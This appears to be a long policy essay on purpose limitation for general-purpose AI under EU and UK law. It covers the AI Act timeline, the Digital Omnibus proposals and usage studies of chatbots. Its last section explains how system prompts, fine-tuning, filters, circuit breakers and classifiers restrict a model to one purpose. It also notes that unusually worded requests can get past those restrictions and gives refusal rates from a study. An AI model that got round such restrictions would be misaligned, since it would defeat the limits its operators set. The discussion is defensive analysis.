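The rules for high-risk systems do not yet apply. The European Parliament and Council postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until December 2027, the high-risk duties therefore do not apply to a chatbot that fits the description in paragraph 12.

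The rules were delayed mainly because companies lacked the technical standards that would show them how to comply. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research, and by October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. The Commission had wanted the start date to depend on when standards and guidance became available. The legislators chose fixed dates instead, CERRE reports, so the rules will apply even if standards are still missing.

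Systems already on the market when the rules start are exempt until their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed. A hospital scanner might keep the exemption for years, but a chatbot whose provider replaces the underlying model every few months probably won't.

### Providers classify their own products

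Critics object that the provider classifies its own product, even though it has the most to lose from a strict classification. A provider can describe its product narrowly, avoid the duties and leave customers to discover what else it can do. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier criticise the Act's reliance on self-declared purposes for this reason. Civil society groups make a similar complaint about the rules for the most capable models. In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), they warn that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify them.

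The defence of this approach is that a provider makes only the first assessment. National market surveillance authorities supervise providers, and the Commission's AI Office supervises most chatbots whose provider also developed the model. These bodies can compare the declared purpose with the advertising, as they would under paragraph 12. A narrow description also limits sales, because a company that excludes recruitment in all its materials can't sell to recruiters. If customers change the purpose, Article 25 transfers the provider's duties to them, so somebody is still responsible.

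This defence works well against a company that advertises one purpose and declares another, but less well against one that keeps its materials consistent while knowing from its usage data that customers ignore them. A provider that claims the exemption for minor tasks must document its reasons and register the system in a public EU database. But a provider that considers its product to be outside Annex III altogether doesn't have to register anything, so an authority may never learn that there was a decision to check. The Omnibus also removed the summary of the provider's reasons from the database entry, though authorities can still request the full assessment.

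For one kind of harm, the European Parliament and Council decided not to rely on the provider's declared purpose. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or sexual abuse material involving children. A provider breaks the ban if it intends its system for this use. It also does so if such output is a foreseeable and reproducible result of the system's design and the provider lacks adequate safeguards, even if its usage policy forbids such images. The provider of a general-purpose image generator therefore has to prevent the output, for instance by filtering requests or training the model to refuse. A customer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such material, so using a poorly protected generator to draw landscapes does not break it.

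## The case against purpose limits for general-purpose AI

Critics of purpose limits want to regulate general-purpose AI mainly by its effects on people. The ban on AI-generated intimate images is an example, because it can apply to a system even if the provider never intended that use. The critics argue that a duty to name the uses of data in advance either blocks valuable uses or becomes paperwork.

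### The big-data critique

Critics made this case before chatbots. In the 2010s they made it about "big data", the search for unexpected patterns in very large datasets. *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (Biega and Finck, 2021) quotes several of the best-known statements. In 2015 Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, and the lawyer Yann Padova wrote that innovation depended on "allowing data to be processed without a pre-determined purpose". In 2016 Padova and the Oxford professor Viktor Mayer-Schönberger argued that big data would reach its potential only if organisations gathered as much data as possible and reused them "for different purposes over and over again". The Dutch legal scholars Lokke Moerel and Corien Prins concluded that purpose limitation "will have to be abandoned". Tal Zarsky, another legal scholar, titled his 2017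 article on the GDPR and big data *Incompatible*.

Biega and Finck defend purpose limitation, but they mention a case that helps its critics. Recordings from voice-operated devices can be used to train software that predicts aspects of the speaker's health. People who asked such a device to set a kitchen timer provided their voices only for that purpose. The company could hardly have named the medical purpose when it made the recordings, because researchers must study many voices to learn which signs of illness they contain. It could ask its users for consent now, but some have closed their accounts, and those who reply may differ from those who don't, which would make the software less reliable.

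The hospital's voice model used the same kind of technology but was repurposed in the opposite direction, from medicine to insurance. Critics argue that how much a new purpose differs from the original one is a poor guide to harm. The GDPR's compatibility test does consider consequences, but the medical use's weak link to the original purpose and the speakers' surprise also count against it.

Critics also complain that stated purposes become formalities. A company that expects to discover new uses will describe its purpose as broadly as the authority allows. If the authority objects, the company's lawyers rewrite the notice, and the engineers may keep working as before. The wordings the CNIL accepts for language models give this complaint some support, since competing developers could all publish the same list of capabilities.

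The complaints that purpose limitation is a mere formality and that it prevents medical discoveries could both be true if the rule affects organisations differently. A cautious university hospital may give up a study because its lawyers are unsure whether the new use of the data is compatible with the original purpose, while a less cautious company writes a vague notice and goes ahead. If that is common, the rule restrains the wrong organisations. That would be as much a reason to make the compatibility test clearer and apply it more evenly as to abolish the rule.

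### The argument applied to generative AI

Stating the uses in advance is even harder for a general-purpose model than it was for big data. The organisation that held the data usually looked for new uses itself, but other companies find the new uses of a general-purpose model, and the developer may never hear of most of them.

The Center for Data Innovation asked the ICO to apply purpose limitation only once someone adapts or deploys a model, partly because it saw the greatest risks in fine-tuning and deployment, when somebody puts the model to a known use. Regulators had warned that scraped data could lead to identity fraud, surveillance, targeted cyberattacks and spam. The think tank replied that the existence of a language model is unlikely to cause any of these, and it compared such models to search engines, which also rely on scraped pages.

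This is right about many harms, such as a job applicant's rejection by a model, which can't happen if nobody uses the model. But the think tank also assumed that a trained model cannot leak personal data, which the EDPB does not accept. The scraped dataset is also a risk before any model exists, because someone may use it to look people up, or a hacker may break into it, as one did with Digi's forgotten test database.

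The think tank also had a more practical objection to the ICO's suggestion that developers with no direct relationship to the people in their data should use public messaging campaigns to tell those people what is happening. A volunteer project that publishes open-weight models can't pay for a campaign, it argued, so such a duty would favour large companies.

The law firm Cripps wanted to reform purpose limitation first, by having organisations explain clearly what a system can do, or what effect it may have in a particular setting, through public notices, supplier commitments or stronger transparency duties. An average person could then check what is going on and, at least in theory, object. Cripps would "reframe" the rule only if this failed. Its proposal is close to what the CNIL already requires, but a notice about capabilities doesn't forbid the developer from using the data for something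 else later.

### What would replace a purpose limit

Moerel and Prins would replace purpose limitation with a test of legitimate interest at every stage, from collection to deletion. An organisation would have to identify a benefit, show that it needs the data to achieve that benefit, and weigh the benefit against the interests of the people concerned. Biega and Finck report that other critics would focus regulation more on how organisations use data than on how they collect it. Legislators can also base duties on a model's capabilities, as the AI Act does for the most capable models.

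| Alternative | What it can stop that a purpose limit misses | What a purpose limit can stop that it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Test of legitimate interest | A broker openly collects the names of people in debt to sell to expensive lenders. The purpose is clear, but the harm may outweigh the broker's interest. | A school passes families' contact details to a charity that runs a good course. The benefit may well outweigh the intrusion. |
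| Rules on harmful uses | An insurer screens callers with a voice model that contains no personal data. | A company reuses old private messages in a way that no legislator has thought of prohibiting. |
| Duties tied to capability | A very capable model helps someone write malicious software, without using personal data. | A hospital reuses its patients' recordings to train a small, cheap model for an employer. |

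The test of legitimate interest cannot fully replace a stated purpose, because it requires the data to be necessary for some purpose. Critics who prefer this test are therefore arguing only against the second half of purpose limitation, the rule on compatible use. They would still have to ask developers to state a purpose, and deciding how precise it must be would be just as difficult.

Rules on harmful uses don't have this problem, and they also protect people whose data wasn't collected for training. But legislators must first recognise a harm and agree on a ban, which may take years, whereas a purpose limit already covers uses that nobody has imagined. Critics object to this breadth because most of those uses are harmless.

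A duty based on a model's capability can apply before release and doesn't depend on the developer's account of its plans. But a model's danger to an individual often has little to do with its capability. The hospital's voice model would fall far below any threshold that regulators set for leading language models.

EU law already contains all three kinds of control, so the case for purpose limitation depends on whether it adds enough to them to justify the burden it imposes. It adds most where an organisation holds data that people gave it for a specific reason, and least where a developer scrapes text that it may be unable to link to a particular person.

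### A deliberate choice

Defenders reply that the EU heard the big-data critique and kept the principle anyway. The GDPR became law in 2016, after Voss, Padova and others had made their case. Hoofnagle and colleagues describe the GDPR as carrying out constitutional commitments, and they quote Stefano Rodotà, who helped draft the Charter of Fundamental Rights. Rodotà compared data protection to the king's promise in Magna Carta not to imprison his knights illegally, and wanted to extend that promise from the physical body to the "electronic body".

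Hoofnagle and colleagues also observe that the GDPR favours companies with a direct relationship to the people whose data they use. The Center for Data Innovation treated the lack of such a relationship as a reason to relax the rule for scraping. It is a reason for caution under the GDPR's logic, because people can't question, complain to or leave a company they have never heard of.

The reply shows that legislators intended the friction with businesses that rely on large amounts of data. They may still have been wrong, and they might not make the same choice for a technology few of them foresaw in 2016. They are now reconsidering that choice, though the Charter's reference to "specified purposes" limits how much they can change.

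### Can systems work with less data?

Biega and Finck reviewed computer science research on systems that profile people, personalise services or make decisions, such as search engines and product recommenders. In many of the studies, each additional batch of data improved the results less than the one before. Biega and Finck use this evidence to answer critics who claimed that such systems need as much personal data as possible. Andreas Krause and Eric Horvitz had found the same effect in 2008 for personalised search, as a search engine collected more details about each user. Later work found a similar pattern in machine translation, language modelling, and image and speech recognition.

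Other studies kept the amount of data the same but made it less revealing. In simulations, researchers randomly shuffled search queries or product ratings in users' profiles and could still personalise the results well, within certain limits on accuracy. Engineers also routinely improve their models by discarding data, such as odd cases or details that don't help with the task. In 2020, Google began deleting new users' web activity after 3 or 18 months by default, which Biega and Finck took as a sign that old data may be dispensable in industry as well.

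They noted that using less data can cause harm. Average accuracy may barely fall while accuracy for some users or demographic groups falls much more, and a company that deletes sensitive details may be unable to check whether it treats groups fairly. They also identified obstacles that have little to do with the quantity of data, including the lack of concrete guidance and the cost of removing personal data from a trained model.

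This evidence dates from before ChatGPT, and most of it concerns systems with one measurable task. The developer of a recommender system can stop collecting ratings when more of them no longer improve the recommendations. A general-purpose model has no single task, and text that doesn't improve its translations may still improve its answers about tax law. Even when more data brings smaller improvements, a company with enough money may still want them. OpenAI trained its 2020 model GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), according to the Center for Data Innovation.

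The studies therefore weaken the claim that useful systems need unlimited personal data. A developer can test whether filtering out names, addresses and medical details makes its model worse, and for many uses the loss would probably be small. But the studies are mostly about data minimisation, and they do not rebut the older complaint that people discover valuable uses for data only after they have collected it.

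### The Data Omnibus: reuse for research

The European Commission proposed the Data Omnibus on 19 November 2025, and it has not yet become law. It would amend the GDPR and laws on cookies, data sharing and security incident reporting.

One of the Commission's amendments would change the purpose limitation rule itself. Under the current Article 5(1)(b), reuse for archiving in the public interest, research or statistics shall "not be considered to be incompatible with the initial purposes" if it follows Article 89. Under the Commission's wording, which Compliance & Risks reproduces beside the current text, such reuse would always count as compatible, whatever the result under Article 6(4). A research team would no longer have to work through the five compatibility factors, but it would still need the safeguards in Article 89.

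This mostly confirms what the law already suggests for a hospital that reuses patient records in a medical study. Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal* reports that the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, support dropping the test for research.

The Commission also wants to define scientific research in the GDPR for the first time, as William Fry's *Insights from the EU Digital Omnibus Package* explains, and far more depends on that definition. If it covered training a commercial model, a developer could reuse old customer data without any compatibility test. The sale of the broadband company's call transcripts is probably incompatible with the original purpose today, but it might then become compatible automatically.

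EDRi (2026), a European network of digital rights groups, objects that a wider definition of research would blur the line between research in the public interest and commercial product development. EDRi would count building and optimising commercial AI systems as research only if the work serves the public interest. noyb rejects the definition altogether, but the EDPB and EDPS (2026) support a common definition because it would make the law more certain and more uniform.

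The Council, which represents the member states' governments, tried to narrow the concept during its negotiations. Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft of 21 May, accepts research by private companies and results with a commercial use, but researchers should work autonomously and independently and contribute to society's general knowledge. The assessment of whether a project qualifies should be made case by case, based on the project's objective characteristics, and "not rely solely on the declaration of the controller". These conditions are in a recital, not an article. A company that keeps its training methods secret would still find them hard to meet, although the draft allows researchers to protect trade secrets.

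### The Data Omnibus: a legal ground for AI

Article 88c, the Commission's best-known proposal on AI, would confirm legitimate interests as a legal ground for processing personal data to develop and operate an AI system or model. As Osborne Clarke explains, authorities accept that building AI can be a legitimate interest, but developers often find it hard to rely on this ground in practice.

The member states changed their minds about Article 88c. In April 2026 a Council draft rejected the article, and Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* treated the matter as settled. The May draft mentioned legitimate interests only in its recitals. Denmark complained in the Council of the EU's *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text* (2026) that it was hard to see any real simplification for AI without Article 88c. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital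 Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) similarly complained that much of the reform had moved into recitals and EDPB guidance. The position the Council adopted on 21 October brings the article back as Article 88bis.

| | GDPR today | Commission, November 2025 | Council, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate interests as a ground for AI | Possible, but no article mentions AI | Article 88c confirms it unless another law requires consent | Article 88bis confirms it |
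| Right to object | The controller can refuse if it has compelling reasons | Unconditional | The existing right in Article 21 |
| Sensitive data in training sets | No exception made for AI | A new exception, with safeguards | An exception only for data that are there incidentally and as a residue |
| Pseudonymised data | The general definition of personal data decides | A narrower definition of personal data | The definition stays, but a new Article 25a covers recipients who cannot identify anyone |

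The descriptions of the Commission's article come from Taylor Wessing, and the descriptions of the Council's position come mainly from Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*. The Council's version appears weaker than the Commission's on the right to object, but it is fairly strict on sensitive data. A company that finds such data must delete them or, if that is technically impossible, keep them out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

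Article 25a, on pseudonymised data, could affect purpose limitation more than the AI article. Under it, data with names replaced by codes would not be personal data for a recipient who can't identify the people they describe. A developer who bought such data would then have no duty under the GDPR to state a purpose or keep to one. The seller would still have to justify the sale, and the data would become personal again if the developer passed them to someone who could identify those people.

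### noyb's objections and the supporters' case

noyb's *AI* (2026), published two days after the vote, calls the Council's text "digital expropriation". According to the campaign group, the text would assume that an AI company's interests override people's rights, even for chats and posts from decades ago and for people who were never its customers. The group also points out that the safeguards the Council added, references to Articles 21 and 24 of the GDPR, would apply without being mentioned.

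It is right about the safeguards, but it overstates the rule. In Cornelißen's account, a company would still have to weigh its interests against those of the people concerned, because this weighing is part of the legal ground. The May draft likewise listed cases in which people's rights prevail, particularly if they are children. Even with a legal ground for training, a social network that wants to train a model on messages from 2012 would still have to show that training is compatible with the reason it collected them, unless the training qualifies as research.

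EDRi warns that a special provision for AI could indirectly weaken purpose limitation. Once the law refers to "AI development", companies may argue that this is a specific enough purpose, and an authority that disagrees will find it harder to win in court.

Supporters mostly argue from legal certainty. CERRE's *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026) counts Article 88c among the package's gains because it confirms that developers don't always need consent for large-scale training, which removes doubts that have held back European AI. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the Irish ministers who led the Council's negotiations promised lower costs for businesses, more innovation and continued high privacy standards. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* gives an estimate of at least 5 billion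 euros in savings by 2029, but that figure covers the whole package, including simpler incident reporting.

Some specialists doubt that the AI article would change much. According to Stevens & Bolton, the EDPB and EDPS consider it unnecessary because developers can already rely on legitimate interests in some cases. The news item *Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the lawyers Daniel Sens and Hendrik Sievers conclude that it essentially confirms existing law. Moerel, who ten years ago wanted to abandon purpose limitation, thinks the Commission's changes for AI training "miss the mark". If they are right, the article would give companies some reassurance but leave the difficult questions about purpose unresolved.

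Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. noyb names Germany among the supporters of the AI provision. Both accounts may be correct, because the German objections Rudl describes concern cookies and the lack of an impact assessment. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027. Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that Parliament's political groups were still far apart in early October. Parliament, Council and Commission then have to negotiate a common text, so any of these provisions could still change or disappear.

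### The United Kingdom's list of compatible purposes

Britain has already changed its law. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 keeps the compatibility test but adds the list of automatically compatible purposes in the ICO's revised guidance. Most of these are public-interest tasks, such as detecting crime, and none covers training AI. A company that wants to train a model on its customers' messages must still apply the test or find another legal route. The Act also recognises certain legitimate interests that organisations need not weigh against people's rights. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that the ICO has updated its guidance on these interests.

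The most likely route for developers is again research, which UK law also treats as compatible if the researchers follow the required safeguards. The Act covers any research that "can reasonably be described as scientific", whether public or private, commercial or not, and expressly includes technological development. This definition is wider than the one in the Council's May draft, which requires independence and a contribution to general knowledge. A British company that tests a new training method could probably rely on it, but a company that retrains its chatbot every month to keep up with competitors would find it harder to show that this work is scientific.

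## Can a purpose be specific when the uses are open-ended?

Cripps told the ICO that people's inputs to a generative model are too unpredictable for a developer to be specific about its purpose, but the ICO and the CNIL expect every developer to try. One way to judge a stated purpose is to check whether it excludes any foreseeable use. If it excludes none, it doesn't limit anything. Excluding absurd uses isn't enough, because any statement does that. A purpose can pass this test and still be too vague for an authority or permit something harmful.

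### Three statements and ten uses

For a language model, the CNIL accepts a stated purpose that lists abilities such as answering questions, generating text and code, translating, and classifying text, and that ends in "etc."

OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) lists training under the purpose "To improve and develop our Services and conduct research". According to a table in the policy, OpenAI trains its models on freely accessible web content, data from partners, and what users share if they have left training switched on or given feedback. It does this partly to improve the models' "general capabilities and safety".

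Revolut, a banking app, offers a much narrower product called AI Support, which it describes as an automated tool that helps answer customer support questions and troubleshoot issues.

All three statements are specific enough to limit how data is used. For example, an outsider can tell from OpenAI's wording that the company may not use someone's chat about debts to set that person's insurance premium. OpenAI's wording is only just specific enough, because the Article 29 Working Party listed "improving users' experience" and "future research" among the phrases that are too vague without further detail. OpenAI's table adds some detail, but "general capabilities" still doesn't specify what the next service will be.

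The results differ for what people do with the finished model. The table applies the test to ten real uses. Nine come from Anthropic's March and June 2026 reports on how people use its Claude models. The tenth, making images, comes from Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, a study of ChatGPT conversations in the United States.

| Use | Excluded by the wording the CNIL accepts? | Excluded by OpenAI's training purpose? | Excluded by Revolut's description? |
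|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting out a payment problem | No | No | No |
| Finding a recipe for dinner | No | No | Yes |
| Getting sleep advice at 5 a.m. | No | No | Yes |
| Seeking emotional support | No | No | Yes |
| Preparing a tax return | No | No | Yes |
| Writing fan fiction | No | No | Yes |
| Writing a database query | No | No | Yes |
| Drafting sales emails to strangers | No | No | Yes |
| Proposing specific investments to a trader | No | No | Yes |
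| Making an image | Yes, unless "etc." covers it | No | Yes |

The CNIL's example excludes one use at most, OpenAI's purpose excludes none, and Revolut's description excludes nine. OpenAI could fairly reply that its statement describes its own processing and that separate usage policies cover misuse. That is how the GDPR works, but it also means that the stated purpose barely limits the model.

### How widely the uses spread

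The overall mix of uses is much easier to predict than what a particular user will type next. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used software to classify a representative sample of conversations from ChatGPT's consumer product, from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80 percent of the conversations. The share of messages unrelated to work had grown from 53 percent to more than 70 percent.

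OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, a summary of the same study, gives the sample as 1.5 million conversations and sorts messages by what the user wanted. Users asked for information or advice in 49 percent of messages and wanted a task done, such as drafting or programming, in 40 percent. The remaining 11 percent were personal reflection, exploration or play. "Answer questions", the first ability in the CNIL's example, therefore covers about half of what people did with ChatGPT, and "generate text" covers much of the rest.

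The shares have since shifted. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, reports that practical advice now leads with 28.1 percent and that coding help has fallen to 4.6 percent. If a developer had listed these categories in 2024, the list would still be accurate, though the proportions would be wrong.

Uses spread much more widely at a finer level of detail. For its March report, Anthropic sampled a million conversations from a week in February 2026 and matched them to O*NET, an American catalogue of the tasks that make up different jobs. The ten most common tasks accounted for only 19 percent of conversations on Claude.ai, its consumer website, down from 24 percent three months earlier. Among requests that software sent to Claude through Anthropic's programming interface, the top ten made up 33 percent. Yet almost all the tasks in the new sample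 had appeared in an earlier one, so although a complete list of uses would be very long, Anthropic could have written most of it from its own records.

The claim that developers can't foresee uses is weaker for companies that already have a product. The developer of a first model has to guess, but a company training its fifth has years of conversations to learn from. It could tell people that earlier versions mostly gave everyday advice, helped with writing and answered medical questions. Most people would understand that better than "text classification".

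The finding has a weakness, though, because O*NET is a fixed catalogue. The software has to file each conversation under an existing task, which may hide new uses. The Rutgers University team, which had a language model classify 3.4 million conversations from 65,689 adults, added a category for subjects that were unclear or missing from its list of 28. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a separate study despite the title, researchers collected 202,590 conversations donated by users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They point out that aggregate reports don't let outsiders look inside the categories.

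Some uses would surprise almost any developer. In autumn 2026, people used general-purpose models to solve dozens of historical ciphers, as AFP reported that October in *'Mixed feelings'*. An engineer decoded an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours with one of OpenAI's models. Probably no developer had listed this use, but the wording that the CNIL accepts covers it anyway, since decoding a letter is a kind of translation and also answers a question. Wording this broad would cover unwelcome uses that nobody foresaw just as easily.

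### Narrow purposes at deployment

The regulators' main reply is that the purpose may be broad in training because it becomes narrow when somebody deploys the model. Several products support this reply by showing that a general-purpose model can serve a specific purpose. Commerzbank (2025) introduced an assistant, Ava, that handles service inquiries, account management and questions about the bank's products. According to the Bank of England's *ChatBoE terms of use*, the central bank's experimental chatbot answers questions about the Bank from its public web pages and can't give legal or financial advice. It runs on ChatGPT, which many people also use for recipes and medical questions.

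But a narrow product can also collect data for a broad purpose. The Bank of England keeps the chats for two years for "training and analysis purposes", without specifying in that sentence what it will train or analyse. Revolut's *Terms & Policies* for business customers allow it to review conversations with its AI assistants for "service-improvement purposes". An outsider can easily tell what these assistants are for, but it is harder to tell what will happen to the conversations afterwards.

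The reply also assumes that a later controller will state a narrower purpose, but often no one does. Most consumer use of ChatGPT has nothing to do with work, and the GDPR exempts purely personal activity, so someone who asks for sleep advice doesn't have to specify a purpose. OpenAI does have to state one for handling the conversation, but its policy describes this as providing its services, "for example to respond to your questions", which is no narrower than the purpose for training.

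Employers who give their staff a general assistant face a similar difficulty. OpenAI's *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026) describes people using AI for tasks outside their usual occupation and then making some of those tasks part of their routine. Eastmoney's *OpenAI研究* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research, says that among about 6,200 American workers, such tasks rose from 13.1 percent of their work with AI in April to 25.9 percent in July. If a European employer had described the assistant's purpose in April as helping staff with their usual duties, and its staff had behaved the same way, about a quarter of their use would have been outside that purpose by July.

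A narrow purpose at deployment is therefore realistic for a product built to do one job. It is much less realistic for a chatbot that people use as it is, which is the case that most worries the critics.

### Permitted uses or excluded uses

A developer could instead list the uses it rules out. This takes far less foresight, because the developer only has to think of what it wants to prevent, and one concrete entry such as "ranking job applicants" is enough to pass the exclusion test. The CNIL's good practice and the European Commission's draft guidelines on the AI Act already encourage developers to state exclusions.

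A list of permitted uses blocks any use that nobody had considered, even a harmless one, while a list of excluded uses allows it, even if it is harmful. If a developer had permitted only business letters, spreadsheets and translation between modern languages, the people decoding old letters would have had to wait for permission to do something harmless. A list of exclusions would have let them go ahead.

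Now suppose an employer discovers that the same model can guess from staff emails who is about to resign. If the developer has excluded only recruitment, its list doesn't cover this. The list of permitted uses does, because guessing who will resign isn't on it. (The employer would also need a valid purpose of its own under the GDPR for analysing the emails.)

Whether to list permitted uses or excluded ones depends on how much harm an unexpected use is likely to do, and to whom. A list of permitted uses makes sense for a model trained on psychiatric patients' voices, since there are few good uses and the obvious bad ones harm people who have little say. For a general chatbot, such a list would block a lot of everyday help, so a list of exclusions is more practical, provided someone keeps it up to date.

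However, exclusions can't replace a stated purpose under the GDPR, because "anything except recruitment" doesn't specify what the data are for. A developer would have to add the exclusions to a positive description of the model and the reason for training it. The exclusions also have to prohibit a use, and a disclaimer doesn't do that. For example, Revolut's business terms include a disclaimer that information from its assistants is not investment, financial, tax or legal advice. This is a warning not to rely on the answers, but it doesn't prohibit customers from asking the questions.

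### Which categories would be specific enough?

A list of categories is much shorter than a list of individual uses, and the usage studies show that a few categories can cover most of what people do. But the categories that are easiest to foresee exclude the least. "Practical guidance" includes both a workout plan and advice on how to turn away tenants who have children.

Another problem with categories based on the type of output, which Anthropic notes, is that knowing what an output is doesn't tell you what it is for. For its June report, Anthropic sorted conversations into more than 30 such types, including explanations, recipes, translations and apps. About 42 percent of the translations were for work and 44 percent were personal, and the split for plans was almost as even. The CNIL's example has the same problem because it also consists largely of types of output.

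Categories based on subject matter come closer to a purpose, but their boundaries are uncertain. In the Rutgers University study, health was the main subject of 10.2 percent of conversations, more than any other subject. When a classifier checked every conversation for any health content, including emotional support, the figure was 22 percent. A developer that excluded "health" would therefore rule out more than twice as many conversations under the broader definition. The same study's category for politics, government and law combines arguments about society with questions about the user's own taxes and benefits, which a sensible rule would treat very differently.

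A more useful category describes what someone does with the output and whom it affects, such as setting an individual's insurance premium or marking a student's exam. Most of the high-risk uses listed in the AI Act take this form. For work, OpenAI's *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026) sorts what people do with ChatGPT in nearly 100 countries into 165 activities, such as preparing teaching materials and developing marketing content. A developer could publish a similar list and cross out the activities it doesn't intend the model for. The list would be short enough to read and would pass the exclusion test.

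A fairly simple study could show whether such a list works in practice. Before releasing a model, its developer would publish the categories of use it expects and those it excludes, in enough detail to pass the test. A year later, outside researchers would compare a random sample of conversations with the list. If nearly all of them fitted the expected categories, the critics would be wrong to say that developers can't specify uses in advance, unless the developer had achieved this only with entries as broad as "answering questions". If many conversations fell outside the list, the critics would be right. The researchers would also have to examine each conversation that didn't fit, because a few landlords screening tenants could matter more than thousands of unexpected requests for poems.

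Only AI companies have the data for this. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that data on real use is concentrated in a handful of laboratories. In a pilot earlier that year, the company let three outside research groups design their own studies of Claude conversations, ran the data collection for them and gave them aggregate results. The same arrangement could work here, although researchers checking a company's own list would need a way to verify that the sample was random.

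## Can an AI system be kept to its declared purpose?

If a provider excludes recruitment in all its documents, customers are not allowed to use the product for that purpose, but it can still rank job applicants. Keeping a system to its purpose therefore also requires restricting the software. There are several ways to do this, and the results of some depend on how the model happens to behave.

### How a purpose becomes a restriction

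Suppose the housing association wants its assistant only to draft replies to repair requests. The easiest method is a written instruction, which takes a few minutes and no technical skill. Companies that build on a general-purpose model usually write a system prompt, text that the software places before each user's message. The association could use it to tell the assistant to handle only repairs and decline everything else. But the model processes the system prompt as text, together with the tenant's message, and nothing outside the model checks whether the reply follows the instruction.

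The association could also fine-tune the model on examples that pair repair requests with good replies and other requests with refusals. The model then declines other tasks even without a reminder in the prompt. It usually keeps the ability to do them, though, and an unusually worded request may get it to comply.

A filter is a separate program that checks messages before they reach the model, or replies before they reach the user. A simple filter might block any reply containing a bank account number. The association would probably need a second model as the filter to recognise whether a message is about repairs, and that model can make mistakes too.

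Finally, the association can limit what the system can reach. If the assistant has no connection to the rent records, no message can make it quote them. If it has a function for saving drafts but none for sending them, it can't send anything. These limits hold however the model behaves, but they don't control what it does with the information it already has. An assistant with no access to records can still write a poem, or judge from a repair request whether the tenant sounds troublesome.

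### Purpose labels on data

Purpose-based access control is the most direct translation of purpose limitation into software. It checks what the data will be used for as well as who is requesting them, which is all that ordinary access control checks. *Messaging with Purpose Limitation* (Wolf, Pallas and Tai, 2021) lists earlier versions for several widely used databases, including Oracle, PostgreSQL and MongoDB, and adds one for messages between machines. In one example, a car-sharing company may use a driver's trip data for billing but not for route planning or personalised advertising.

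The company would set this up in four steps:

1. It arranges its purposes in a tree. "Running the service" might branch into "billing" and "route planning", and "route planning" might include "traffic forecasts".
2. It labels the data with allowed and prohibited purposes. For this driver's trips, it allows "running the service" and prohibits "route planning".
3. Each program that requests the data declares one purpose.
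4. The software compares the declared purpose with the labels. It releases the data only if the declared purpose, or a broader one above it in the tree, is on the allowed list, and none of these is on the prohibited list.

| Declared purpose | Covered by an allowed purpose? | Covered by a prohibited purpose? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | Yes | No | Released |
| Route planning | Yes | Yes | Refused |
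| Traffic forecasts | Yes | Yes, as part of route planning | Refused |
| Advertising | No | No | Refused |

The software refuses requests to use data for advertising even though nobody prohibited that use, so the company doesn't have to foresee every unwanted use. If the driver withdraws consent for a purpose, the company changes the labels, and later requests for that purpose fail.

This works because a database keeps its records separate and every request has to pass the same checkpoint. But the software checks only the declaration. A program can declare "billing", get the trip data, and then pass it to the advertising department. The company therefore has to control which programs may declare which purposes, and check afterwards what they did with the data. This is fairly easy for a billing program that does the same thing every month.

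### What labels lose inside a model

The check still works if a language model fetches documents from a labelled database. When the housing association's assistant requests a tenant's file for "repairs", the database can return the repair history and withhold a letter from the tenant's doctor.

Once the letter is in the model's context, the text the model uses to write a reply, the database can no longer withhold it. The letter may influence any part of the reply, and nothing inside the model can allow its use in one sentence and block it in the next. The software could copy the label into the context with the letter, but the label would then be just another instruction.

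Training removes the checkpoint. It adjusts the same weights in response to thousands of documents, so afterwards there is no separate letter to label or withhold, and the developer can label only the model as a whole. This could work for the hospital's voice model, if the hospital hosts it and answers only requests for diagnosis. For a model trained on millions of web pages with different labels, the developer would have to find a purpose that all the labels allow, and there probably isn't one.

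An operator can also check an AI agent when it calls a tool, which it has to do whenever it queries a database, sends a message or buys something. Darapaneni and colleagues would apply what they call action control at that moment. Software can check a tool call much as it checks a database request. An inference is far harder to check, because the agent may draw it without calling any tool.

### Do models decline other tasks?

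*Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues, 2024), an early study by IBM researchers, tested whether a general model can be restricted to a few tasks. It used small open-weight models that are now well out of date. In one experiment, a model from the French company Mistral was supposed to handle six kinds of language task, such as summarising articles and classifying reviews, and refuse everything else. For the methods that needed training, the researchers used mathematics and programming as examples of what to refuse. They also tested the model on other kinds of request, such as recipes and biology questions.

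| Method | Permitted requests refused | Mathematics and programming refused | Other off-purpose requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the system prompt | 10% | 70% | 42% |
| Fine-tuning on permitted tasks and refusals | 1% | 95% | 28% |
| "Circuit breakers", training that disrupts the model's internal processing of off-purpose requests | 10% | 100% | 79% |
| A small classifier that reads the model's internal activity and decides whether it may answer | 19% | 100% | 91% |

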